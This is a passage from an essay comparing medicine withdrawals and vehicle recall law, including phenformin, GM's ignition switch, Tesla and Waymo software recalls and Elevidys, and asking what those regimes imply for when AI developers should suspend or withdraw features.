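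Countries rarely cite lack of efficacy as the reason for withdrawing a medicine. Charles, Onakpoya and colleagues (2019), in *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries*, examined 97 medicines that at least one country had withdrawn and at least one other still listed as essential. Harm was the reason for 98% of the withdrawals and lack of proven efficacy for 2%. The sample excludes medicines that every country has abandoned, so the efficacy share may be different among all withdrawn medicines. Charles and colleagues warn against assuming that countries are wrong to list a medicine withdrawn elsewhere. Bangladesh banned the antibiotic neomycin in 1982, for example, but the drug may still be a reasonable choice for some of the 105 countries that list it.

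### Phenformin and the "imminent hazard"

Hearings take time, so Congress added an emergency power. *P.L. 75–717* (1938), as published by the Social Security Administration, allows the Secretary to suspend a medicine's approval immediately on finding "an imminent hazard to the public health". The company gets an expedited hearing afterwards, and the Secretary may not delegate this decision to the FDA.

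The Secretary first used this power on phenformin, a diabetes pill for adults who did not depend on insulin. It could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of those who developed it. In October 1976 an FDA advisory committee unanimously recommended taking the drug off the market. The following April the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned the Secretary to suspend it. The FDA opened ordinary withdrawal proceedings in May, with hearings due to begin in October. On 25 July 1977 the Secretary suspended the approvals without waiting for the hearings and gave the makers 90 days to end general sales.

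Seven doctors and six patients asked a federal court to block the Secretary's phenformin order. District Judge Corcoran refused in *Memorandum and Order*. The FDA had estimated that lactic acidosis killed between 0.125 and 2 of every 1,000 phenformin users a year, or between 4 and 60 people a month. The ordinary proceedings would take another six to twelve months, during which as many as 700 people might die. The Secretary had acted without waiting for a narrower estimate, although the highest figure was about fifteen times the lowest.

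The Secretary had judged whether the hazard was imminent by five criteria:

- the severity of the harm the drug could cause before the ordinary proceedings ended
- the likelihood of that harm in the same period
- the risk to current patients from losing the drug, given the other treatments available
- the likelihood that the ordinary proceedings would end in withdrawal anyway
- the availability of other ways to protect the public

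The first two criteria give the expected harm of leaving the product on the market (pL in the dose assistant example). The third gives the burden of suspending it, B. The fourth affects switching costs, because if the proceedings will probably end in withdrawal, the costs of bringing the product back are unlikely to arise. The Secretary counted harm only over the months the proceedings would take, which is the right period when the choice is between acting now and acting after a full inquiry.

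The plaintiffs argued that a danger the FDA had known about for so long could not be imminent. Following earlier pesticide cases, Judge Corcoran thought it enough that serious harm was substantially likely during the time the proceedings could realistically be expected to take, even if there was no crisis. Old data could support the finding because the FDA had worked out the size of the risk only after re-examining them. The makers had hoped that new label warnings would reduce the deaths, but the Secretary doubted that the warnings would work soon enough, and Corcoran found that doubt reasonable.

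The plaintiffs also objected to the 90-day delay and to a scheme that would keep supplying the few patients who needed phenformin. They argued that an imminent hazard required the Secretary to act at once and for everyone. Corcoran disagreed and called both arrangements "eminently reasonable". An emergency suspension can therefore give people time to move to a fallback and exempt those who have none.

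Corcoran had to decide only whether the Secretary's decision was arbitrary, and did not rule on whether phenformin's risks outweighed its benefits. The case therefore shows what evidence is enough for a suspension, but not the minimum needed. A decision from the 1980s helps to locate that minimum. Pink Sheet's *Phenylbutazone/Oxyphenbutazone Labeling Revisions Requested by Heckler* reports that Health Secretary Margaret Heckler declined to treat two anti-inflammatory drugs as imminent hazards and asked for label changes instead. The FDA's best estimate for the two drugs was 16 deaths per million users from two blood disorders, which Heckler compared with 60 to 1,000 per million for phenformin. The phenformin range in Corcoran's ruling is about twice as high, but 16 is well below both ranges.

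### Defects in cars

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, a manufacturer must recall vehicles that do not meet a federal safety standard or that have a safety-related defect. The defect rule is the more useful model for AI, because few binding technical standards apply to it. The Act defines safety as protection against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury in them. It barely defines "defect", so the courts had to define the term.

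The first of two leading cases concerned the wheels of about 200,000 General Motors pickup trucks from the early 1960s. Some wheels had broken, and GM blamed owners for overloading their trucks. In 1975 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a vehicle is defective if a part has a significant number of failures in normal use, where "significant" means only more than trivial. Whether the number is significant depends on how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail, and how much the vehicle's safety depends on it. The government does not have to identify the engineering cause. Failures from overloading that the manufacturer could have foreseen count, but failures from extreme abuse or ordinary ageing do not.

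Two years later the same court considered what makes a risk unreasonable. The case concerned Cadillacs from 1959 and 1960 whose pitman arm, part of the steering linkage, was liable to snap, leaving the driver unable to steer. GM pointed out that this mostly happened at low speed, for example during parking, and had injured few people. The court held that a sudden loss of steering was still an unreasonable risk. A regulator who finds such a defect can therefore demand a recall before there has been a serious crash.

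### Investigation and the five-day rule

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces the Act. Its investigators screen complaints from owners and reports from manufacturers. If they see a pattern, they open a preliminary evaluation and ask the manufacturer for data on failures, crashes and warranty claims. They then either close the case or begin an engineering analysis, which involves more detailed testing and statistics. If they find a safety defect, they ask the manufacturer to recall the vehicles.

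A manufacturer that refuses to recall a car can contest NHTSA's initial decision at a public meeting before the agency makes a final one. If it still refuses, the government has to prove the defect in court on the balance of probabilities. This is much harder than defending the phenformin order, where the Secretary only had to show that the decision was not arbitrary. Few cases reach court, because manufacturers usually agree to a recall earlier.

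The manufacturer itself must also report a defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it is related to safety. If it has no repair yet, it must still report on time and send the missing details later. It must write to owners within 60 days, and again once the repair is ready. The repair is normally free, and the manufacturer can replace the vehicle or refund its price instead. Dealers may not deliver unrepaired new vehicles, but owners may keep driving theirs, so a recall often leaves the product in use.

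Under the five-day rule, the period starts when the manufacturer concludes that a defect exists, so a manufacturer may avoid reporting by not reaching that conclusion. In another GM case, a federal court held in 1983 that the duty also applies to a manufacturer that should have recognised the defect. This is hard to enforce because the company holds the evidence. In 2014 GM paid a $35 million penalty for reporting a faulty ignition switch late, when some of its staff had known about it for years.

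### Recalls of software

NHTSA applies the same test to software. In 2016 guidance, it classified vehicle software as motor vehicle equipment and warned manufacturers of automated systems to allow for foreseeable misuse, including inattention.

Tesla's recall of December 2023 also concerned such misuse. Its Autosteer feature keeps a car in its lane while the driver remains responsible. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021, after Teslas using the company's driver-assistance system hit parked emergency vehicles, and eventually reviewed 956 crashes. It concluded that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. The repair was a software update, sent over the internet, that made warnings more prominent and locked drivers out of Autosteer if they repeatedly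 ignored them. As with the overloaded trucks, the defect lay in how the product behaved under predictable misuse, even though no part had broken and the software worked as Tesla had designed it.

In April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, because Teslas with the update were still crashing. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and that drivers could easily reverse that part.

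In December 2025, the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled 3,067 cars (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*) because they had been driving past stopped school buses. Waymo had finished installing the corrective software on 17 November, so the formal recall changed nothing in the cars, but it gave NHTSA a dated claim to check. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the agency began an inquiry on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the software was installed. If Waymo had changed the software without a recall, outsiders would have found it harder to show that the change had not worked.

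Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that an update for this fault was already in place. The other was for cars that drove into closed freeway lanes, which had happened 11 times (Hale, 2026, *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*). Waymo had no final repair for that fault and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. California had barred them from its freeways days before.

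Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault, but after the Cadillac case that is no reason to delay a recall. Waymo also did not have to finish a repair before admitting the defect. The recall put the fault on record, and the restriction reduced the danger until engineers could correct it. The repair may be difficult. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that earlier in 2026 Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones.

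### The two tests compared

| | Medicine | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Do the risks outweigh the benefits? | Does a defect create an unreasonable risk? |
| The product's other merits | Weigh against the risks | Do not excuse the defect |
| A safer alternative appears | Can be enough to tip the balance | Matters mainly if comparable parts fail less often |
| Usual outcome | New warnings, narrower use or removal | Free repair |

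The difference probably comes from what each maker can repair. A Cadillac with a new pitman arm is as useful as it was before, so the regulator can demand the repair without asking how useful the car is. A drugmaker cannot replace the part of a molecule that damages the heart. If it changes the molecule, it has a different drug, which needs its own trials and approval. Removing a medicine takes away its benefits along with its harms, so the regulator has to compare them.

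Suppose the dose assistant's fault is certain but mild, and the injuries cost $50,000 a day, half of what the feature saves users. Under the balance test, the company could keep the feature on, perhaps with a warning, and leave the fault in place indefinitely. Under the defect test, it would have to repair the fault. If the repair costs $500,000 and works, it would prevent that much in injury costs within ten days, and users would keep the feature's benefits.

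The defect test is less helpful when no repair exists. It establishes that Waymo must correct the closed-lane fault, but not whether the cars should stay off freeways until it does. That decision requires comparing the danger with the value of the freeway rides, which is a balance test over a short period.

### Which test suits an AI system

A general-purpose model is more like a medicine. Its developer cannot remove one bad behaviour from the weights like a faulty part, and retraining to remove it may alter others. Under the "more than trivial" rule from the truck case, every such model would count as defective, since all of them give many wrong answers. The court's other comparisons are more useful here, because a developer can ask whether the model fails more often than its predecessor or its rivals, and how much depends on the answers.

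The balance test needs two changes to apply to a general-purpose model. A drug regulator weighs risks and benefits for particular approved uses, but a general-purpose model has no such list. If the developer added up all its uses, the hours it saves programmers could outweigh deaths from bad medical advice, so that no single failure would justify action. The developer should instead do the calculation for each major use that it can restrict separately. It should also measure benefits against the fallback, as in the dose example, because the previous model may do nearly everything the new one does.

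The defect test suits a single feature better. The dose assistant has one job, and pharmacists can measure how often it fails. The company can switch it off or correct it while the rest of the product keeps running, so the product's other merits don't need to be weighed against the defect. The test's treatment of foreseeable misuse also applies to AI. A developer that knows people will try to jailbreak its model cannot dismiss a successful jailbreak as the user's fault, just as GM could not dismiss predictable overloading. Because no developer can prevent every jailbreak, the question would be whether the remaining risk is unreasonable.

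Some faults begin in one feature but turn out to involve the whole model. If a model can help someone make a dangerous pathogen, a safety classifier is the closest thing to a repair. The developer can treat the problem as a defect and correct it while the classifier works, but has to consider withdrawing the model if attackers keep getting past the classifier.

A feature can also do harm without malfunctioning. A companion chatbot that makes lonely users more dependent on it may be working as its maker intended. The Tesla recall shows that NHTSA will sometimes treat a design as a defect because of how people respond to it, but those drivers were misusing Autosteer. If people use the chatbot as its maker intended, the defect test is little help, and a regulator would have to ask whether the product does more harm than good.

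## How long withdrawals take, and on what evidence they rest

Dangerous medicines often stay on sale for years after the first report of harm, and carmakers can know of a defect for more than a year before issuing a recall. When regulators do withdraw a medicine, they mostly rely on reports about individual patients, because nobody has yet run a controlled study. These findings come from research on products that were eventually withdrawn or recalled, which measures delay fairly well but can't show how often similar warnings proved false.

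### From first report to withdrawal

In a 2015 study, Onakpoya and colleagues searched World Health Organization lists, regulators' websites and reference books, and found 407 medicines that had been withdrawn from the market in at least one country. They kept the 95 for which deaths were a documented reason for withdrawal, and measured the time from the first reported death to the first withdrawal in any country. Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 31 (38%) were withdrawn within a year, 12 (15%) during the second year, and 38 (47%) after more than two years.

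The average delay was four years when patients had died at normal doses and 13 years when they had died of overdoses. Some drugs took far longer. Doctors reported the first death from the painkiller metamizole in 1952, but no country withdrew it until Norway and Sweden did in 1974 (Sweden later allowed it again for a few years). These figures understate how long many patients remained exposed, because they count only the time until the first country acted. Only 26 of the 95 drugs were withdrawn from every market, and 16 stayed on sale in some countries after at least two others had withdrawn them.

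The same three researchers then looked at withdrawals for any kind of adverse reaction. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* gives these median times:

| Interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first reported reaction | 8 years | 4 years |
| First reported reaction to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
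| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

The time from first report to withdrawal ranged from one to 15 years for the middle half of all the drugs.

The shorter times for newer drugs partly result from how researchers build such samples, so they don't by themselves show progress. A drug launched in 2005 could enter this sample only if it had left a market by 2014, so it cannot show a delay of more than nine years. The sample omits equally dangerous drugs from 2005 that were still on sale. In *Drug Withdrawal Due to Safety*, Craveiro, Lopes and colleagues (2020) met the same problem in a separate sample of 133 drugs withdrawn between 1990 and 2010. They found that the average time from launch to withdrawal was 20.3 years for the whole sample but only 3.3 years for drugs launched after 2000, and warned that rare side effects of the newer drugs had had little time to appear.

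This bias should also make the time between first report and withdrawal appear to shrink. The 462-drug review nevertheless found no consistent shortening among drugs launched after 1960, which makes the lack of progress more convincing. The review's one sign of improvement is that from 1985 onwards, more than 80% of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole sample.

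### Levels of evidence

The review also graded the best evidence available on each drug before the year of its first withdrawal. It used an Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine scale that ranks types of study by how well they rule out other explanations. A case report describes a patient who took the drug and fell ill, but who might have fallen ill anyway. A cohort study compares people who took the drug with people who didn't, though the two groups may differ in other ways. A randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, which removes most of those differences, and a systematic review combines the results of several studies.

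| Level | Best evidence available | Drugs withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (strongest) | Systematic review | 6 (1.3%) |
| 2 | Randomised trial | 27 (5.8%) |
| 3 | Cohort or other non-randomised follow-up study | 43 (9.3%) |
| 4 | Mainly case reports | 330 (71.4%) |
| 5 (weakest) | Reasoning from how the drug acts in the body | 56 (12.1%) |

More than four-fifths of the withdrawals therefore rested on the two weakest levels of evidence. Craveiro and colleagues, who also asked national medicines agencies for their records, found a similar pattern, with 64.7% of withdrawals based on individual reports and 18% on clinical trials. Dependence on case reports has declined, from 85% of the withdrawn drugs launched in the 1950s to 64% of those from the 1990s and 35% of those from 2000 to 2008, although the last group contains only 26 drugs. These percentages count the drugs for which case reports were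 the best evidence.

A low level on this scale does not always mean weak evidence. As with the hospital's report about the dose assistant, the strength of a report depends on how much more likely it is if the product is at fault. One patient died within minutes of an injection of technetium fanolesomab, a substance used in medical scans, and few other explanations fit such a death. A heart attack in an elderly person taking a painkiller is much weaker evidence against the drug, because many elderly people have heart attacks anyway. The evidence that the painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks came from randomised trials.

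Withdrawing a product can itself provide evidence that it was causing harm. Asthma deaths in New Zealand fell markedly after the country removed the asthma drug fenoterol. Cases of a rare muscle and blood disorder also fell markedly after regulators withdrew the supplement L-tryptophan in 1989.

The grades describe the evidence researchers could find in the published literature, which may differ from what persuaded the people who decided to withdraw a drug. When rofecoxib's manufacturer withdrew it, for example, it cited trial data it had not published.

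### Whether the withdrawals were justified

In a later study, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, in *Post-marketing regulation of medicines withdrawn from the market because of drug-attributed deaths*, asked whether regulators could have done something milder. They took 83 drugs withdrawn because of deaths, leaving out deaths from overdose, and put four questions to each:

1. Can doctors identify the patients who are most at risk?
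2. Can they monitor patients for early signs of the reaction?
3. Can they prevent it?
4. Do the drug's benefits still outweigh its harms for patients as a whole?

Depending on the answers, an algorithm recommended letting informed patients decide, adding a caution to the label, barring some patients from the drug, or revoking its licence.

They judged 80 of the 83 withdrawals justified. One of the three exceptions was clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy white blood cells. Blood tests can catch this in time, so a caution would have been enough. The others were the antidepressant nomifensine and an injected form of the nausea drug domperidone, which had killed patients when doctors exceeded the recommended dose.

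The figure of 80 is generous. The algorithm recommended revocation alone for only 62 drugs. The researchers also counted as justified 17 withdrawals for which it rated a milder measure equally acceptable. They included the withdrawal of propofol, an anaesthetic, too, although the algorithm recommended only barring some patients from it. Aronson had helped devise the algorithm, so the test was not fully independent. The algorithm also assumes that the drug caused the deaths, so it can't identify drugs that were withdrawn over deaths they didn't cause.

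The study's search for later research is a better test of whether regulators were right. Other scientists had investigated the link between drug and reaction for 57 of the 83 drugs, and found evidence of it for 52 of those (91%). Nobody had investigated the other 26. Only 12 drugs had such a study before the year of withdrawal, and the median study came three years after withdrawal. Regulators had therefore usually acted without confirmation, and were usually right about the drugs that were investigated. Publicly funded research found serious harm from three drugs (fenoterol, the schizophrenia drug sertindole and the diet drug benfluorex), but researchers funded by the manufacturers disputed it.

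A success rate of 91% may also mean that regulators waited too long. The company with the dose assistant was right to suspend it when the chance of a fault was 9%. If regulators had often withdrawn drugs on suspicions that weak, later research would have cleared far more of them. Instead they seem to have waited until the harm was probable, and the median number of reported deaths before the first withdrawal was nine.

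Such a high threshold may be appropriate for revoking a licence, which can deprive patients of a drug permanently, but it is harder to defend for a short suspension. In the 2015 study, Onakpoya and colleagues suggested that an agency could suspend a drug temporarily after a report of a death while it asked other agencies about similar cases. They also proposed using a less strict statistical test, a 90% confidence interval, to decide whether a result deserves investigation when the suspected harm is death.

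### Why faster detection did not bring faster action

Reports of harm now arrive sooner after a drug's launch, partly because more patients take each new drug and regulators collect reports in large international databases. But doctors and regulators still find it hard to judge whether the drug caused the harm, and few reports lead to a study that would settle the question. Onakpoya and colleagues cite earlier research on 63 suspected reactions described in five medical journals in 1997, of which 52 received no further detailed evaluation.

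They also suspect that regulators delay while they wait for further studies. Waiting can be worthwhile when a result is due within days, as in the dose assistant example, but it is much harder to justify when a study takes years and patients keep taking the drug.

Lexchin's commentary on the 2015 study, *Why are there deadly drugs?* (2015), points to how regulators work. One agency gave more than three times as much money and staff to approving drugs as to monitoring their safety. Doctors also leave most adverse reactions unreported, with a median under-reporting rate of 94% across 37 studies. Manufacturers can slow decisions too. After a trial raised concerns about rofecoxib and the heart, the FDA wanted a warning on the label, but negotiations with the industry took over a year and the text went in a less prominent section. Lexchin acknowledges that nobody has collected the data to show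 which of these problems matters most.

Manufacturers have a strong financial reason to resist withdrawals. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* (Bennett, Hoque and colleagues, 2020) examined 15 drugs and one device, nearly all of them very large sellers. Combined annual sales of these products fell from $29.1 billion to $4.9 billion after FDA advisers met to discuss their safety. The makers of four of the drugs paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions. Of 18 doctors who had published such reactions, 11 said they had suffered for it, and five of those described threats from manufacturers. Bennett and colleagues chose the products from cases they and their collaborators already knew, so the study does not show how common such conduct is.

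### Delays in recalling cars

In the car industry, researchers can measure the delay from an earlier point, when the company itself learns of a problem. For *The Recall Decision Exposed*, Astvansh, Ball and Josefy coded manufacturers' own accounts of 2,120 US recalls between 2009 and 2018. They recorded when each company became aware of the defect, when it decided on a recall and what it did in between.

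*Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) linked these dates to NHTSA's files on the investigations it opened or closed between 2009 and May 2021. For recalls that followed an investigation, the average time from awareness to recall was 579 days. The standard deviation was 646 days, so a few very slow recalls probably pull the average up. The five-day reporting rule does not prevent such delays, because the company largely controls when the five days begin.

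NHTSA was also slow, opening an investigation on average 1,735 days (nearly five years) after the earliest complaint linked to the case. By then it had received an average of 44 complaints, and the manufacturer had received 222. A company therefore usually has several times as much evidence as the regulator, and has it sooner.

The investigations themselves also overran. NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation within 120 days and an engineering analysis within a year, according to Motor1, but the averages in Damavandi and Astvansh's data were 203 and 539 days. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2023), which audits the US Transportation Department, examined a sample of 35 investigations from 2018, 2019 and 2021, of which 33 missed their targets, according to The Independent. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that 26 of the 27 from the first two years were late, which means that seven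 of the eight from 2021 were also late, even though NHTSA had introduced new procedures in 2020. An earlier audit had already criticised the agency's data analysis, staffing and training, according to Work Truck's *DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (2015).

Eilert and colleagues (2017) found that carmakers took longer to issue a recall when the problem was more severe, even though a larger possible loss justifies acting on weaker evidence. Vath (2017), in *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls*, reports two explanations from Satish Jayachandran, one of the researchers. The first is that nobody inside the company wants to be responsible for a serious problem, so information about it is shared poorly. The second is that severe problems may need more investigation before engineers can be sure they have eliminated them. That is a reason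 to take time over the repair, but it does not justify delaying a warning to drivers. The study also found that companies suffered more in the stock market the longer they delayed.

Investors may nevertheless give companies a reason to wait for each other. In *Hiding in the Herd*, Mukherjee and colleagues analysed 3,117 car recalls from 1966 to 2013 with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. They found that 73% of recalls came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first. The first company to issue a recall had a fall in share price up to 67% larger than those that followed.

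The clusters do not prove that companies hold recalls back. Carmakers share suppliers, so one faulty part can lead to several recalls at once, and one company's announcement may prompt others to check their own cars. *Recall campaign timing* (2025), which used data from 2010 to 2015, supports part of the argument. It found that waiting for competitors helped a company, though the benefit shrank as the delay grew, and that going first had advantages for sales.

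One remedy is to make companies disclose when they first knew of a defect. Roddel (2021) reports in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* that the FDA requires this date in recalls of drugs and medical devices, while NHTSA did not require it for cars. Kaitlin Wowak, a researcher on the clustering study, argued that such a rule would discourage carmakers from waiting, because anyone could calculate the delay.

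### The General Motors ignition switch

The best-known case of delay inside a company is GM's recall of the Chevrolet Cobalt and several of its other small cars. The ignition switch turned too easily, so a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. This stalled the engine, cut the power assistance to the steering and brakes, and disabled the airbags. GM hired a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long, and he reported in 2014.

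GM began to hear about the stalling in 2004. Its engineers classified the problem as one of customer convenience because drivers could still steer and brake. They did not realize that the airbags would not work. In 2005 they considered several repairs but adopted none, and GM advised dealers to tell owners to take heavy items off their key rings. The following year the engineer responsible for the switch approved a stronger version without changing the part number. Colleagues who later tried to work out why airbags failed in older Cobalts but not in newer ones had no sign that the part had changed.

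In 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper linked a fatal crash to the switch. GM had the trooper's report, but its investigators did not use it for years. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of a woman who had died in a Cobalt took old and new switches apart and found the explanation, which was a difference between them. GM announced the first recall in February 2014 and eventually recalled about 2.6 million cars for the fault. Roddel's article associates the defect with 124 deaths.

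More complaints would probably not have helped much. GM knew early on that the switch could slip, so the probability of a fault (p) in the threshold formula was close to 1. Its engineers underestimated the loss (L), and once they had classified the problem as one of convenience, nobody was responsible for reconsidering it. The evidence that would have corrected them was spread among engineers, lawyers and the police. The regulator, NHTSA, also missed the problem. Its staff discussed opening an investigation in 2007, but the agency decided against it.

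### Warnings that never led to a withdrawal

All the drug studies start from withdrawn products. Suppose 500 drugs attract similar reports of deaths, 100 of them are dangerous, and regulators withdraw 60, including 55 of the dangerous ones.

| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Left on sale | 45 | 395 | 440 |
| Total | 100 | 400 | 500 |

A researcher who studies only the withdrawals will find that regulators were right 92% of the time, even though only 20% of the drugs with such reports in this example are dangerous. The researcher will also miss the 45 dangerous drugs still on sale. Their delays are still growing, so the average delay among withdrawn drugs is too low. The finding that 71% of withdrawals rested on case reports also leaves out drugs that stayed on sale. It shows that regulators have often accepted such evidence, but not how often they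 had similar reports and rightly did nothing.

Researchers would have to start from the warnings and find out how each one turned out to get the missing figures. The follow-up of 63 suspected reactions from 1997 started from warnings, but controlled studies provided supporting data for only three of them. Most of the others remained untested, so the follow-up provides almost no evidence about how many were false alarms.

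The records on cars are better, because NHTSA also publishes the investigations that end without a recall. Of the 577 investigations it closed in the period Damavandi and Astvansh studied, 268 (46%) produced no recall. This is not a false-alarm rate, because an investigation can end without a recall when the evidence is too weak, and NHTSA also closes a preliminary evaluation when it upgrades the case to an engineering analysis.

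Investigated cars are also unusual. NHTSA says it influenced only 36 of the 1,000 recalls of vehicles and equipment (such as tyres and child seats) in 2023, although those 36 covered 22% of all recalled items. A company that recalls its cars promptly gives the regulator little reason to investigate, so the average of 579 days probably overstates the delay in an ordinary recall.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of this problem because it covers all 950 such devices that the FDA had authorised up to November 2024, including those never recalled. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common cause. The early recalls suggest that testing before authorisation missed faults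 that ordinary use soon exposed. The study can't show how many complaints about the other 890 devices were well founded. Many of the 950 devices analyse scans or heart signals for a single purpose, so their recall rate is a poor guide to the failure rate of a chatbot.

### What carries over to AI

These delays are not a suitable standard for AI. The median time from first report to withdrawal for newer drugs is three years, longer than most AI models stay in service, so a developer that took as long would usually have replaced the model before deciding whether to withdraw it. According to NHTSA's *2024 annual recalls report*, nearly 80% of vehicle recalls have a final remedy within 60 days, whereas the developer of a hosted model can switch off a feature in minutes. That removes most of the delay after a decision, but not the delay between the first report and the decision, which medicine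 has not consistently shortened.

AI developers can often establish cause much faster than drug regulators. If a hospital reports a wrong dose, the company can find the exchange in its logs, put the same question to the same version of the model a thousand times and count the errors. It can then count similar questions from other hospitals to find the total number of uses, a figure drug regulators usually lack. If the suspected harm is mild, it can also assign users at random to the old or the new version and complete the equivalent of a randomised trial within days. A company with these tools has less excuse for leaving a feature in doubt for months.

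The tools work best when the harm is visible in the answer. Logs show that the assistant recommended too much of a drug, but not whether a nurse gave it to the child. Logs are even less useful if the suspected harm is that a chatbot deepens a user's depression, because depressed people may use chatbots more. Reports of such cases have the same weakness as a report of a heart attack in an elderly patient taking a drug, since the harm might have happened anyway. To establish the cause, a developer would need comparison groups and months of follow-up, and would have to decide what to do with the feature in the meantime.

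AI developers are likely to have the same incentives to delay as carmakers, because they also receive most of the complaints and lose money if they act on them. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each may prefer to let another admit it first. *Before It's Too Late*, a study that combines a model of a profit-seeking manufacturer with data on cars, found that such a company will consider delaying a recall when it notices the defect early or when publicity would do more damage to sales. Both conditions could easily hold for a new AI product. Nobody has yet tested this on AI companies, which do not have to publish when they first learned of a fault.

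A company could also easily repeat GM's mistake. Software teams routinely sort complaints into categories, and an engineer who doesn't know that nurses act on the assistant's answers can mistake a wrong answer about a drug dose for an ordinary quality problem. If the company measures only how often the assistant is wrong, it may estimate p accurately and still keep the feature on too long, because nobody has checked how the errors affect patients.

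## Voluntary and mandated withdrawal

Companies carry out most withdrawals themselves and usually call them voluntary. Some acted before any official had noticed a problem, while others gave way to a regulator that could have forced them. Withdrawals take four main forms:

| Form | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The maker acts alone | The maker | Merck stopped selling rofecoxib in 2004 because of results from its own trial |
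| The maker acts on request | The maker, knowing what the regulator wants | Pfizer withdrew Bextra in 2005 when the FDA asked it to |
| The two sides negotiate | Both | Tesla recalled its cars over Autosteer in 2023 while disputing NHTSA's analysis |
| An authority issues an order | The authority | The US Health Secretary suspended phenformin in 1977 |

There is no sharp line between voluntary and mandated withdrawal, because a maker asked to withdraw a product considers what will happen if it refuses. A carmaker that expects to lose in court may recall its cars early, while it can still influence the terms, and call the recall voluntary. Regulators also often prefer requests to orders, because an order needs formal findings that the maker can challenge.

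### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. A single infusion uses a modified virus to carry a shortened gene into muscle cells. In March 2025 its maker, Sarepta Therapeutics, reported that a teenage patient had died of liver failure, and in June it reported a second teenager's death from the same cause. Both patients had lost the ability to walk. That month Sarepta stopped shipping the therapy for patients who could not walk but kept supplying it for those who could.

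In July the public learned that a third patient had died, a 51-year-old in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same type of virus. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys and announced that the company had refused. Sarepta said it had seen no new safety signal among patients who could walk. Three days later it agreed to pause shipments temporarily, saying it needed a productive working relationship with the agency.

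On 28 July the FDA recommended lifting the pause for patients who could walk, and Sarepta resumed shipping Elevidys to them. The agency had investigated the death of an eight-year-old in Brazil who had received Elevidys, and concluded that the therapy was not the cause. In November it approved a new label that limited Elevidys to patients who can walk and carried a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, about liver failure.

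The pause was voluntary only in the legal sense. The FDA never issued an order, but it could have suspended the product's licence if it had found a danger to health. Sarepta also needed the agency's approval for the new label and for its other therapies, so refusing was risky.

Because it only made a request, the FDA also did not have to justify itself. An order would have needed stated grounds, which a court could have examined as Judge Corcoran examined the phenformin order. The agency asked for a complete halt, then dropped most of that request ten days later without explaining in any detail what it had learned about patients who could walk. The final label set the same limit Sarepta had set in June, which suggests the company's narrower measure was about right, although nobody could have been sure of this in July.

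### The argument for mandatory powers

The argument for letting an authority order withdrawals rests on four premises about makers:

1. They bear only part of the harm their products do.
2. They hold most of the evidence about that harm.
3. They lose sales if they act.
4. They fear being the first to act.

If these claims are true, a company left to itself will tend to withdraw a dangerous product too late, and someone outside the company needs the power to step in.

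A company that bears only part of the harm may suspend a feature only at a much higher probability of a fault than it should. Suppose the maker of the dose assistant would have to pay a quarter of the injury costs, or $500,000 a day, and would lose $150,000 a day in revenue by suspending the feature. It would suspend only if the probability of a fault exceeded 30%, although the threshold that counts everyone's losses is 5%. After the hospital's report the probability is 9%, so the company would leave the feature on when it should be off.

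The objection is that a scandal can cost a company more than the injuries do. If bad publicity raised the maker's own loss to $4 million a day, its threshold would fall below 4% and it would suspend the feature too readily. This could well happen if reporters traced a child's death to a logged answer. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, so its loss can't exceed the harm from a catastrophe. If its model helped to start an epidemic, other people would bear nearly all of the harm, whatever the courts decided.

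If the maker knows most about the evidence, that can count against mandatory powers as well as for them, because an authority that overrules the maker may make a worse decision. Strictly, the maker's greater knowledge supports only a duty to disclose. But a regulator with no power to act on alarming evidence can do little except publish it. Disclosure also doesn't settle disputes about what evidence means. The FDA and Sarepta both knew of the deaths but disagreed about what those deaths implied for patients who could walk.

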